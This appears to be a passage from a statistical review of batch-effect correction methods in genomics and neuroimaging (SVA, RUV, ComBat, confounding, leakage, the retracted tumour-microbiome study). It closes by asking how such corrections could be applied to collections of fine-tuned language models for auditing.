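All the methods so far need to know which batch each sample came from. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, developed a method for factors that nobody recorded. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) relies on the fact that a hidden factor with a broad effect leaves a similar pattern in many genes. If the samples came from people of different ages, for example, the same samples will tend to have unusual values for every gene that depends on age. The method works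 as follows:

1. Estimate the group effect for each gene and subtract it, leaving a table of residuals.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to the residuals to get a series of patterns across the samples, strongest first.
3. Shuffle each gene's residuals among the samples, which destroys any shared pattern, and repeat the decomposition. Do this many times, and keep only the original patterns that explain more variance than chance would produce.
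4. For each remaining pattern, select the genes whose original measurements are associated with it.
5. Decompose the original measurements of those genes, and take the pattern that correlates most strongly with the residual pattern. This is the surrogate variable.
6. Add the surrogate variables to the regression for every gene, with a separate coefficient for each gene.

The method can't correct a confound without returning to the original measurements in step 5. The residual pattern from step 2 is uncorrelated with the groups because step 1 removed everything that was correlated with them, including part of the hidden factor. In the worked example, the residuals in batch 1 are −2.5 for each A sample and −7.5 for the B sample. In batch 2 they are 7.5 for the A sample and 2.5 for each B sample. Adding this pattern to the regression leaves the estimated gap at 9, while adding the true batch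 pattern (0 for samples in batch 1 and 1 for samples in batch 2) gives the correct gap of 4. Step 5 can recover something close to the true pattern if enough genes respond to the batch but not to the group.

Leek and Storey tested SVA on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 genes, 20 samples and one hidden factor. SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5 per cent of the studies, and its average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.95. They then made the hidden factor correlate with the groups, at 0.50 on average. SVA found one surrogate variable in 94.5 per cent of these studies, with an average correlation of 0.94. But the standard deviation of that correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.22, so the surrogate variable must have matched the hidden factor poorly in some studies.

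Leek and Storey also tried SVA on kidney samples from 133 patients, looking for genes whose activity changes with age. The samples came from two parts of the kidney, but Leek and Storey left this information out of the analysis. The main surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with the part of the kidney. Without any correction, 422 genes seemed to change with age. With the surrogate variable, the number was either 538 or 563 (the paper gives both), and 96 per cent of these were among the 795 genes found when the analysis included which part each sample came from. SVA was therefore a good but incomplete substitute for the missing information.

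SVA can't distinguish hidden patterns that come from the laboratory from those that come from biology. In a yeast study, it removed the effects of a few locations in the genome that each influence hundreds of genes or more. Leek and Storey wanted those effects removed because they obscured the effects of genetic differences close to each gene, but a researcher studying those few locations would have lost the effects of interest. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists this as a disadvantage of SVA, along with the need to recompute the surrogate variables for every new dataset.

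### Using genes that should not respond

Another way to find hidden factors is to look at negative controls, which are genes that the condition under study does not affect. If a negative control differs between the groups, something other than the condition must have caused the difference. Methods known as RUV, for "removing unwanted variation", use this idea. Controls include spike-in RNA, which laboratory staff add to every sample, and housekeeping genes, which perform basic functions in all cells. Spike-ins can reveal only technical effects, whereas housekeeping genes can also reveal differences between the people who gave the samples, such as ancestry.

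Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, write the model for the whole table of measurements as

*Y* = *X*β + *Z*α + *E*.

*X* records each sample's group, and β is the group's effect on each gene. *Z* contains the hidden factors (it is unrelated to the *Z* in ComBat), α is their effect on each gene, and *E* is noise. For a negative control, β is zero, so its measurements reflect only hidden factors and noise.

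The version called RUV2 first estimates *Z* by extracting the main patterns from the control genes. It then runs a regression for every other gene, with the group and the estimated *Z* as explanatory variables. Suppose the laboratory in the worked example also measured a control gene, which read 5 in all the batch 1 samples and 8 in all the batch 2 samples. This pattern identifies the batches perfectly, and the regression recovers the true gap of 4.

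RUV4 uses the same information in a different order. It starts with variation within the groups, which the group effect can't influence. Between batches 1 and 2, the control gene rises by 3 and the gene of interest by 10, so the gene of interest responds 10/3 times as strongly to the hidden factor. Between groups, the control gene's average rises from 5.75 in group A to 7.25 in group B, a gap of 1.5 that the condition can't have caused. The hidden factor must therefore account for 1.5 × 10/3 = 5 of the gene of interest's raw gap of 9, which leaves 4 as the estimated effect of the condition.

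The answer depends on choosing a control gene that doesn't respond to the condition. If the condition raised the control gene by 1 unit in group B, the control gene's gap would be 2.5. RUV4 would then attribute 8.3 of the 9 units to the hidden factor and leave a gap of only 0.7. In practice, analysts use many control genes, so one bad choice usually does less damage. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* reports that a version called RUVs, which uses differences between replicate samples, is quite robust to the choice of controls. RUVs can even treat every gene as a control if the researchers properly randomized the assignment of samples to batches, but it doesn't work if batch and group coincide perfectly.

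### What the methods share

Gerard and Stephens show that the RUV methods all solve the same problem. They divide the genes into controls and others, and divide each gene's variation into a part that lines up with the groups and a part that doesn't. For the worked example, this gives four numbers:

| | Control gene | Gene of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 1.5 | 9, of which an unknown part is unwanted |
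| Change between batches, within a group | 3 | 10 |

Three of the cells contain only unwanted variation. The fourth mixes it with the effect researchers want to measure. Every RUV method uses the three to predict the unwanted part of the fourth, then subtracts it. RUV2 starts with the column for the controls, and RUV4 starts with the bottom row. Gerard and Stephens see no clear reason to prefer either order, and point out that any technique for filling in missing entries in a table could predict the unwanted part.

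The equation *Y* = *X*β + *Z*α + *E* also covers other methods. If *Z* contains the recorded batches, the equation is the two-way model. SVA instead estimates *Z* from the residuals. ComBat also lets the scatter differ between batches, and it shrinks the estimated batch effects. The main practical choice is where the information about *Z* comes from: laboratory records, patterns shared by many genes, or genes that should not respond.

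SVA and RUV2 keep the hidden factors, *Z*, in the model instead of outputting cleaned data, but this only partly solves the problem of false confidence. Most RUV methods treat their estimate of *Z* as exact, so they ignore the error in it. Gerard and Stephens built a Bayesian version, RUVB, that carries this uncertainty through to the final result.

### Checking a correction

One way to judge a correction is to look at the p-values of genes that the condition does not affect. If the method is well calibrated, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5 per cent of them are below 0.05.

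Random assignment to groups does not guarantee evenly spread p-values in a single experiment, even when no gene is connected with the grouping. Gerard and Stephens took 20 samples from a large gene-expression dataset and split them at random into two groups of ten, so that no gene had any real connection with the grouping. They did this three times, without correcting for hidden factors, and each time the p-values were far from evenly spread. If a hidden factor affects thousands of genes, a single chance alignment with the groups affects all those genes' p-values together. Leek and Storey found that p-values are too small when the hidden factor happens to correlate with the groups and too large when it doesn't.

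In Leek and Storey's simulations, SVA restored an even spread, but those simulations had only one hidden factor, which is simpler than most real data. Gerard and Stephens based their simulations on real measurements and got less reassuring results. RUVB was competitive with the other methods, but they concluded that reliable calibration is hard to get consistently across datasets. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method that worked well on other datasets will give trustworthy p-values on a new one.

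Another common check is whether the batches look alike after correction. Shaham, Stanton and colleagues (2018), in *Removal of Batch Effects using Distribution-Matching Residual Networks*, found a case in which this check was misleading. They measured 25 proteins in thousands of individual blood cells from the same patients on two different days. They then trained neural networks to transform the first day's measurements to match the overall distribution of the second day's. Unlike the methods above, these networks can learn corrections more complex than shifts or changes of scale.

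Shaham and colleagues compared two designs. One adds a learned adjustment to the original measurement, which favours small changes and so assumes that the true batch effect is small. The other computes the corrected measurement from scratch. For one patient's untreated blood, the distance between the two days' distributions fell from 0.56 to 0.17 with the first design and to 0.18 with the second. Two random subsets from the same day were 0.12 apart, so both corrections seemed to work well. But the second design moved killer T cells, a type of immune cell, to the wrong place, where they no longer matched the same cells from the other day, while the first design placed them correctly. The overall match between the batches could not have shown which design had kept the biology intact.

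## Why does correction fail when batch and group coincide?

In the worked example, the analyst could separate the two effects because each batch contained samples from both groups. Suppose the laboratory had instead put all the A samples in batch 1 and all the B samples in batch 2. The gene's level is still 4 units higher in group B and batch 2 still adds 10 units, so every A sample reads 10 and every B sample reads 24. The analyst sees a gap of 14 units and has to decide how much of it is due to the group.

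Let μ be the level of group A in batch 1, *g* the effect of belonging to group B and *b* the effect of being in batch 2. The readings give two equations:

μ = 10 and μ + *g* + *b* = 24.

These fix the sum *g* + *b* at 14 and leave the split open.

| Group effect *g* | Batch effect *b* | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| −6 | 20 | 10 | 24 |

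The second row gives the true values, but all four rows fit the data perfectly, including the last, in which group B has the lower level.

A regression program stores the layout as a design matrix with one row per sample. Each row has a 1 for the baseline, then a 1 if the sample is from group B and 0 otherwise, then a 1 if it is from batch 2 and 0 otherwise. Every A sample has the row (1, 0, 0) and every B sample has (1, 1, 1), so the second and third columns are identical. Adding any amount to *g* and subtracting the same amount from *b* leaves every prediction unchanged. Statisticians call such effects non-identifiable. A program that minimizes the sum of squared effects among the equally good fits will report 7 for each, but that even split comes from the program's rule, not the data.

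More samples only repeat the same two rows, so they can't settle the split. Extra batches don't help either if each contains only one group. With group A in batches 1 and 2 and group B in batches 3 and 4, the group column is the sum of the columns for batches 3 and 4. Measuring more genes adds a new *g* and a new *b* for each gene. The two effects become separable only when some batch contains both groups. (Three groups need not all meet in one batch. If one batch contains A and B and another contains B and C, the analyst can compare A with C through B, provided there is no interaction.)

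*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* reports that in gene-expression data the batch difference is usually much larger than the treatment difference. Researchers often pick the genes that differ most between groups for further study, and in a confounded experiment this puts the false positives at the top of the list. Paul's comparison of healthy SFT models with DPO models has the same confounded design, with the training method as the batch.

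### What partial alignment costs

Most real collections lie somewhere between balance and full alignment. Nygaard and colleagues worked out how much information is left in them. As before, the two-way model weights the gap in batch *i* by *w*ᵢ = 1/(1/*a*ᵢ + 1/*b*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the batch's numbers of A and B samples. If the noise has variance σ², that gap has variance σ²/*w*ᵢ, so the weighted average has variance

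Σ*w*ᵢ²(σ²/*w*ᵢ) / (Σ*w*ᵢ)² = σ²/Σ*w*ᵢ.

The sum ν = Σ*w*ᵢ is the effective sample size. An analyst who receives cleaned data and ignores the batches will use the nominal sample size, ν₀ = 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the total numbers of samples in groups A and B. The nominal size is larger than the effective size unless every batch has the same ratio of A to B.

Suppose there are 60 samples from each group, with 50 from A and 10 from B in batch 1, and 10 from A and 50 from B in batch 2. Each batch has a weight of 1/(1/50 + 1/10) = 8.3, so the effective size is 16.7. An analyst who treats the batch-corrected data as if it had no batches would instead use 1/(1/60 + 1/60) = 30. The true variance of the estimated gap is 30/16.7 = 1.8 times what that analyst calculates.

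In the next table, the split of group A between batches changes from row to row, and group B has the reverse split. The last column shows the share of genes with no real difference that would pass a test meant to let through 5 per cent of them.

| A samples in batches 1 and 2 | Effective size | Nominal size | True variance ÷ calculated variance | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 5% |
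| 40 and 20 | 26.7 | 30 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 50 and 10 | 16.7 | 30 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 55 and 5 | 9.2 | 30 | 3.3 | 28% |
| 59 and 1 | 2.0 | 30 | 15 | 62% |
| 60 and 0 | 0 | 30 | No estimate | – |

A mild imbalance of groups across batches does little harm. As batch and group get closer to coinciding, the effective sample size falls toward zero while the nominal sample size stays at 30.

If *s* is the share of group A in batch 1, the ratio of effective to nominal sample size in these mirrored layouts is 4*s*(1 − *s*). This ratio doesn't depend on the number of samples, so adding more in the same proportions doesn't reduce the overconfidence in the results. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this using random numbers for 20,000 genes, with group ratios of 5:1 in one batch and 1:5 in the other. After ComBat, small p-values were too common whether there were 12, 120 or 1,200 samples.

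The error is worse for the smallest p-values, which matter most when a study tests thousands of genes. With a variance ratio of 1.8, a threshold of 0.001 flags 1.4 per cent of unaffected genes. Testing 20,000 such genes would therefore give about 280 false positives, when the analyst expects 20.

This explains why Nygaard and colleagues found 2,011 genes after cleaning the multiple sclerosis data but 11 with batch in the model. Several chips contained only one of the two drugs, so their samples counted towards the nominal size but added nothing to the effective size. The 2,011 is not the original study's result. The original researchers prepared the data differently and counted two technical replicates of each sample as separate observations, which also strongly influences the result.

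Including batch in the statistical model makes the stated uncertainty accurate, but it can't recover the information lost to imbalance. In the 50 and 10 layout, 120 samples give the same precision as about 67 in a balanced one. Subtracting an estimated batch effect from the data also leaves behind the error in that estimate. If the error is larger than the original batch effect, the correction makes the data worse.

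### Why cross-validation doesn't catch the problem

Researchers who build classifiers often rely on cross-validation instead of p-values. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. This can detect a classifier that has memorized its training samples, but not one that has learned to recognize the batch, because the test samples come from the same batches as the training samples.

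Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates Obtained by Cross-Validation*, measured the resulting bias. They randomly assigned samples from a real gene-expression dataset to two groups and added a simulated batch effect to many of the genes. The groups did not really differ, so no classifier could do better than chance on new data, and the four types they tried got about half of the new samples wrong. Cross-validation estimated this error rate roughly correctly when batch and group were unrelated, but its estimate fell as the two became more closely aligned and reached zero when they coincided.

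They then removed the batch effect with ComBat, giving it each sample's group so that it would preserve group differences. When batch and group were partially confounded, cross-validation was still too optimistic. Soneson and colleagues suggest that ComBat had kept the part of the batch effect that lined up with the groups. Nygaard and colleagues' explanation, that errors in the estimated batch effects can push the groups apart in any gene, seems to fit better. About half of the genes that the classifiers selected after correction had no simulated batch effect, whereas leftover batch effects would have favoured genes that had one. ComBat had also processed the whole dataset before the split, so the training and test parts shared the estimation errors.

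When batch and group coincided, Soneson and colleagues could not set ComBat to preserve the group differences, because that would have preserved the batch differences too. They corrected for batch alone, and the classifiers then scored much worse than chance in cross-validation but no better or worse than guessing on new data. To see why cross-validation gave such low scores, suppose each group has four samples and correction has brought both averages to 0. If an A sample at 3 and a B sample at −3 are held out for testing, the three remaining A samples must average −1 and the three remaining B samples 1. The classifier learns that group B is higher and gets both test samples wrong.

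Correction helped when Soneson and colleagues added real group differences and kept the confounding low. ComBat then produced better classifiers, and cross-validation estimated their performance accurately. With heavy confounding, the estimates were badly wrong again.

### A confounded comparison with an unconfounded check

Simulations don't show how much this matters in real data, where researchers rarely know the right answer. In *Meffil*, Min, Hemani and colleagues (2018) studied DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which one type of array measures at about 485,000 sites. A British project, ARIES, had measured blood from umbilical cords and from adolescents, with the samples randomly spread over the batches. They compared the two groups and found 14 sites that differed, which is a good substitute for the right answer because the batches were randomized. When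 they replaced the ARIES cord blood with cord blood from another project, GOYA, so that age and batch coincided, they found 38,950 sites, which included only seven of the 14.

Both comparisons used data already corrected with functional normalization, which relies on control probes. These are parts of the array that respond to technical conditions but not to biology. Min and colleagues then added the control measurements to the regression, and the number of sites fell to 199, none of which was among the 14.

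A few of the controls distinguished the two projects perfectly. That is probably why the correction failed, since a control that identifies the batch also identifies the age group when the two coincide. Methods such as RUV4 use changes within a group to estimate how strongly each gene responds to the hidden factor. If batch never varies within a group, the controls can show that the batches differ, but not how much that difference affects any other measurement.

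The 14 sites are probably not a complete list, because the unconfounded comparison may have missed small differences. The GOYA samples also came from different people, so some of the 38,950 differences could be biological differences between the projects rather than laboratory effects, though neither would be an effect of age. Of the 38,950 differences, 62 per cent were in the same direction as in the unconfounded comparison, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

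### How a correction can add the confound

Correcting for a batch that coincided perfectly with group made Soneson and colleagues' classifiers look worse than chance. Correction can also make useless features look perfectly predictive. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied confound regression, which fits a straight line to predict each feature from the confound and keeps only the residual. They fitted the lines using only the training samples, the usual precaution against leaking information from the test samples.

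As an extreme case, Hamdan and colleagues used the target itself as the confound. This matches the situation where batch and group coincide, because the batch label is then also the group label. In one dataset, the task was to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features. The correction removed everything in each feature that a straight line could predict from the target. This should have left the tree with less information, but its AUROC rose to 0.98. They then shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroys any connection with the target. The AUROC was 0.48 before correction and 0.99 after it.

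The information came from the subtraction. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 among customers who opened a deposit and 0.51 among the rest. Subtracting each group's average leaves −0.50 or 0.50 for the first group and −0.51 or 0.49 for the second. Both groups now average 0, as intended, but the decimals reveal which group a customer belongs to. The same happens to test customers, because the correction uses each customer's own value of the confound. The corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, so a researcher inspecting them would probably have noticed nothing.

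Only a flexible classifier can exploit such gaps. Across ten public datasets, correcting for the target made logistic regression worse, as it should. Decision trees improved on eight of the datasets, random forests and a small neural network on seven, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary on five. Continuous features also leaked if their distribution was skewed. After correction, a random forest explained 23 per cent of the target's variance from 100 skewed features unrelated to the target, but none from 100 normally distributed features. Such details of the data may be why Soneson and colleagues got errors in the opposite direction. A researcher who corrects a fully confounded dataset therefore can't predict which way the score will be wrong.

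Leakage can occur even when the confound and the group only partly coincide. Hamdan and colleagues also tried to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from people without it, using 6,016 speech features from 126 people. The AUROC was 0.71 without correction and 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and a depression score. The depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. Removing only that score gave an AUROC of 0.91, and the AUROC was still 0.84 when the speech features had been shuffled first. A clinic that relied on the corrected classifier might have diagnosed ADHD in people who were depressed.

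A rise in accuracy after correction is therefore a warning of leakage, though it can also mean that the correction removed noise. In a recent example, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions of scores on a cognitive test after removing sex, age and education than before, and concludes that these had leaked into the predictions. Shuffling the features, then correcting them and training again, can help tell the two explanations apart, because any success must then come from the correction. But a failure to predict from shuffled features doesn't rule out leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the leak depended on how the feature and the confound varied together, and shuffling also destroyed that relationship.

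### Cancers identified by missing microbes

The best-known suspected leak is in a study of microbes in tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore and colleagues searched for microbial sequences in more than 18,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection covering 33 types of cancer. They reported that most types had their own microbial signature, and most of their classifiers were between 95 and 100 per cent accurate.

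The data came from several sequencing centres, so Poore and colleagues first applied a correction called Voom-SNM. It puts the counts on a logarithmic scale, estimates the effects of technical variables such as the sequencing centre, and removes them.

*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the numbers before and after this step. The most important feature for recognizing one cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. Before correction, none of the 79 adrenal samples had any reads (sequenced fragments) from the virus, and only one sample in the whole collection did, with two reads. After correction, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655 and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could identify the cancer from this number alone.

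To find out how far the problem extended, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a classifier could learn from. They replaced each zero with its corrected value and used the original study's code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancers. The median classifier detected 94 per cent of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90 per cent of the others. For 14 of the cancers, the AUROC was at least as high as in the original study.

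Nobody has established exactly how the correction did this, and Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know where it went wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to how tumour types were divided among sequencing centres. Ten types, including the adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina, so an adjustment for the centre would also mark the type of tumour. That can't fully explain *Hepandensovirus*, because if the centre alone had determined the value, the other tumours from North Carolina should have shared it, and there were probably far more than 77 of those.

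*Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), the original researchers' reply, points out that the correction did not use cancer type as an input. It also reports new classifiers trained within each of seven sequencing centres, once on raw data and once on corrected data. The raw and corrected versions did equally well and relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that classifiers did not need the correction to succeed within a centre. It is weaker evidence about the original classifiers, which used all the centres together and could have relied on differences between them. It also does not explain why classifiers succeeded with the table of zeros, since no classifier could have used those microbes in their raw form.

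Austin and Korem (2025) offered a different defence in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, arguing that a column of zeros can become informative without any leak. Their main example is the centred log-ratio, which divides each count by the geometric mean of its sample and takes the logarithm. Suppose one sample has 0, 99 and 99 reads from three microbes and another has 0, 9 and 9. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst first adds 1 to every count. The geometric means are then about 21.5 and 4.6, and the zero becomes −1.33 in the first sample and −0.67 in the second (in base 10). If one cancer tends to have more microbial reads than another, the absent microbe's transformed value helps to distinguish them. Austin and Korem note that this calculation uses one sample at a time, so it can't pass on the labels of other samples.

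Their point weakens the argument that informative zeros mean the labels leaked. It doesn't restore the biological claim, because a classifier that reads the total amount of microbial material from a shrimp virus's value still provides no evidence about the virus. Their point also doesn't seem to explain the adrenal samples well. Totals differ from sample to sample, but 71 of these samples had the same value to nine decimal places, which looks more like the result of a shared adjustment.

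The raw counts were also wrong. The original analysis had misclassified many human sequences as bacterial, and *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas project*, a later recount of 5,734 samples, found that the published figures were often more than 1,000 times too high. *Nature* retracted the study in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. Other papers had cited it 610 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024). The editors concluded that some of the findings were no longer supported, but did not attribute this to one error or the other. At least a dozen further studies had used the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on predicting cancer prognosis, after failing to reproduce its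 results with updated methods.

Some researchers do specify the distinction they want such a correction to preserve. *PTTM* describes a tumour database whose developers used the same two-step method and specified tumour versus normal tissue as the difference to preserve. A classifier trained on such data to separate tumour from normal tissue will be tested on samples whose labels have already influenced their features.

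### Declining to answer

If a correction method always returns a corrected dataset, users can't tell from the output whether the data could support the correction. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can return no corrected dataset. The paper uses brain scans from many sites and treats the batch as a cause. It defines a batch effect as the difference between the measurement a person gets at one site and the measurement the same person would have got at another. If one site scanned teenagers and the other pensioners, a difference between the sites' measurements may be due entirely to age.

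The usual regression assumes a shape for age's effect, normally a straight line, and extends the line to ages a site never scanned. In simulations, Bridgeford and colleagues found that this method worked when the true relationship was straight, even with little overlap in age. When the relationship was curved, the regression gave a wrong estimate of the batch effect unless the ages overlapped almost completely. With little overlap, the corrected batches could differ as much as the uncorrected ones.

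Their own method, Matching cComBat, uses only comparable people to estimate the correction:

1. Estimate from each person's age, sex and other recorded traits how likely that person was to be in each dataset. Remove people for whom any of these probabilities is unusually low or high.
2. Choose one dataset as the reference and match its members to similar people in the others. Sex must match exactly, and traits such as age must be close.
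3. Discard everyone without a match, and estimate the batch effect with ComBat from those who remain.
4. If necessary, apply the estimated correction to discarded people who resemble the matched ones.

A companion method tests whether two datasets differ at all. It reports that there is no answer if fewer than 30 people remain.

The same rule would give sensible results for the 120 gene samples. If the two batches had 50 and 10 samples from group A, one-to-one matching on group would keep ten A and ten B samples from each batch, and the rule would allow a comparison of these 40. With 55 and 5, matching would keep only 20 samples, too few for the rule to allow a comparison. Matching discards samples that the two-way model could have used, so it is most useful for traits such as age, where a model would have to guess the shape of the trait's effect.

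Bridgeford and colleagues applied the test to all 351 pairs of 27 datasets, which together covered more than 1,700 people. The test could not compare 242 of the pairs, including one made up of an all-female dataset and an all-male dataset with no ages in common. It detected a batch effect in 66 per cent of the remaining 109. A conventional test that adjusted for the same traits gave a result in all but extreme cases, such as that pair, and found a difference only 27 per cent of the time. It never found one when the overlap was poor, which a researcher could easily have taken to mean that the datasets were safe to combine.

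Nobody knows the true batch effects in these scans, so the real data can't show that the new method's corrections are more accurate. They do show that the choice of method affects the results. After correction, Bridgeford and colleagues looked for brain connections that differ between the sexes. The 100 strongest differences found with each conventional method overlapped more with each other than with the 100 strongest found with their own method.

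The method also relies on three assumptions that can't all be fully checked with the data. The first is that each person has a definite measurement for every site, and that the recorded one is the measurement for the site where the scan took place. The second is overlap, which the method does check, although its minimum of 30 people is a choice. The third is that no unrecorded trait influences both where people were scanned and what the scan shows. All 27 datasets had records of only age, sex and continent. If one site had recruited patients and another healthy volunteers of the same age and sex, the method would have matched them and attributed the effects of the illness to the scanner. Recording more traits would reduce this risk, but it could also reduce the overlap, so even more pairs might have had no answer.

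Scanning the same people at every site would make the third assumption mostly unnecessary. This works if the people do not change between scans, or if the researchers randomize the order of the sites.

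## Can batch correction be applied to a collection of trained models?

Applying the genomics methods to trained models would require a table with one row per run and one column per weight or activation feature. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies ComBat or surrogate variables to such a table for language models. The evidence for this proposal therefore comes from studies of single steps and from corrections of other kinds of data.

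Each column has to mean the same thing in every row. This holds for models fine-tuned from one base if the features are entries of the weight difference, or activations measured along fixed directions. Singular patterns don't work as columns, because their signs are arbitrary and the strongest pattern in one model may be the second strongest in another. The table would also be much wider than a geneticist's. Each weight difference in Paul's component analysis had about 352 million entries, and there were at most 18 models.

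| Nuisance factor | Treat it as | Correction | What the correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Random effect | Estimate its variance and subtract nothing | Reruns of the same recipe |
| Optimizer or training method | Categorical batch | Two-way model, or ComBat if each method has few models | Every objective under every method |
| Training length | Continuous variable | Regression on the number of steps, or rescaling | Overlapping lengths, or evidence that length changes only size |
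| Unrecorded choices | Hidden factor | Surrogate variables or negative controls | Many runs, and a way to tell the factor from the objective |

### Seeds and training methods

An auditor can't subtract the effect of a suspect model's seed, because the developer probably used a seed that no reference model shares. Statisticians treat such a factor as a random effect, which means they assume each run's deviation is a random draw and estimate how widely the draws vary. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed such a statistical model for machine-learning experiments, with one random term for the seed and another for the hyperparameters.

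Two runs per recipe are enough to estimate the seed variance if there are many recipes. When two runs of a recipe differ by δ, δ²/2 is a rough estimate of that variance, and averaging over recipes makes it more precise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did this for small language models in 16 configurations, with five runs of one configuration and two of each of the others. The models' prediction error had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between runs. With only one run per configuration, the noise had to be inferred from the spread of the effects themselves, and the estimate was 0.0102 nats. Pooling assumes that all recipes are equally noisy. Chen and colleagues' reruns were about three times as far apart with full-weight training as with adapters, so an analyst should pool only similar recipes.

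The batch correction model probably needs only one seed term, because *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that changing any one source of randomness, such as the data order, made image classifiers vary as much as changing all the sources together.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two architectures for agents that act in simulated mazes, using the same 30 seeds for both. It divided the variation in scores into parts due to the seed, the map, the combination of the two and evaluation noise. If prompts take the place of maps and every model receives the same *m* prompts, a model's average varies between runs with variance

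σ²(run) + [σ²(run × prompt) + σ²(noise)]/*m*.

Suppose the first term is 1 and the terms in the bracket add up to 9. Increasing the number of prompts from 9 to 900 lowers the variance from 2 to 1.01, and no number of prompts can bring it below 1.

The training method has a few distinct values, so it can be treated as the batch. A two-way model would estimate one shift per method for each feature. ComBat would also allow the spread to differ between methods, which is useful if some have more run-to-run noise than others. But ComBat shrinks each feature's shift towards the average across features, and there is little reason to expect a query matrix in layer 2 and a value matrix in layer 25 to shift alike. Running ComBat separately on each kind of matrix would weaken that assumption.

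A harder problem is that a training method may affect different objectives differently. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways, using DPO, SFT on conversations or SFT on documents. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how well four interpretability tools revealed the quirk.

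The ranking of the methods also changed across quirks and tools. The main pattern was that quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues had worked them into the model's original DPO stage. This suggests a sizeable interaction *I* between method and objective, which both ComBat and the two-way model leave out. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how well the tools worked and did not compare individual features. An analyst could add an interaction term, but would then need several runs for every pairing of method and objective.

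In that experiment, the learning rate varied along with the method. Settings probably vary with the method in most real collections too, since developers choose them to suit it. If both are nuisances, an analyst can treat each combination of method and settings as one batch, without separating their effects.

### A worked example for training length

Suppose that the objective sets the sign of a feature and the training length sets its size:

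| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective A | +1 | +2 |
| Objective B | −1 | −2 |

If the collection contains equal numbers of all four kinds of model, the average is 0 at both lengths. Centring by length then changes nothing, so A stays above B.

Now suppose that every A model had short training and every B model had long training, so the readings are +1 for A and −2 for B. Centring subtracts the short-training average of +1 from the A models and the long-training average of −2 from the B models. Both end up at 0, which removes the difference between the objectives. Dividing each reading by its magnitude instead gives +1 for A and −1 for B, which preserves the difference.

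Because training length and objective coincide perfectly, their effects can't be separated without an assumption. Dividing by magnitude assumes that longer training multiplies the feature and never shifts it. But the same readings could arise if the objective had no effect and every model moved from +1 to −2 as training went on. Dividing by magnitude would again give +1 and −1, and the analyst would report a difference between objectives that doesn't exist.

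With a single feature, dividing by the absolute value leaves only the sign. For a real model, the analyst would divide the whole weight difference by its norm, which keeps the proportions between the entries. Khilar's rescaling did much the same for models trained at a low learning rate.

Rescaling also discards any information that size carries about the objective. There may be none, since in Paul's pilot, adapters for the two DPO objectives had the same size profiles when trained for the same number of steps. But in Bao and colleagues' matched pairs, size alone separated compliant from refusing models when most of the data was harmful, so rescaling would have removed a useful clue, or a misleading one if the size difference came from the repetitive refusals.

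### Does longer training change only the size?

An investigator can test whether training length changes only the size of the weight difference, and not its direction, by training models toward each objective, saving them at intervals, and computing the cosine between early and late weight differences from the same run. If only the size changes, the cosine is 1. In practice, the cosine can be lower, but the direction must change much less with training length than with the objective. The test needs several seeds and both objectives, because the direction may change more during training toward one objective than toward the other.

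Some theory supports a nearly constant direction. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) analyze gradient descent that uses the whole dataset for every step in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. After one step, the weight difference is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. If later gradients point the same way, further training lengthens this difference without changing its direction. In image models, the gradients from the first five passes through the data had cosines above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass.

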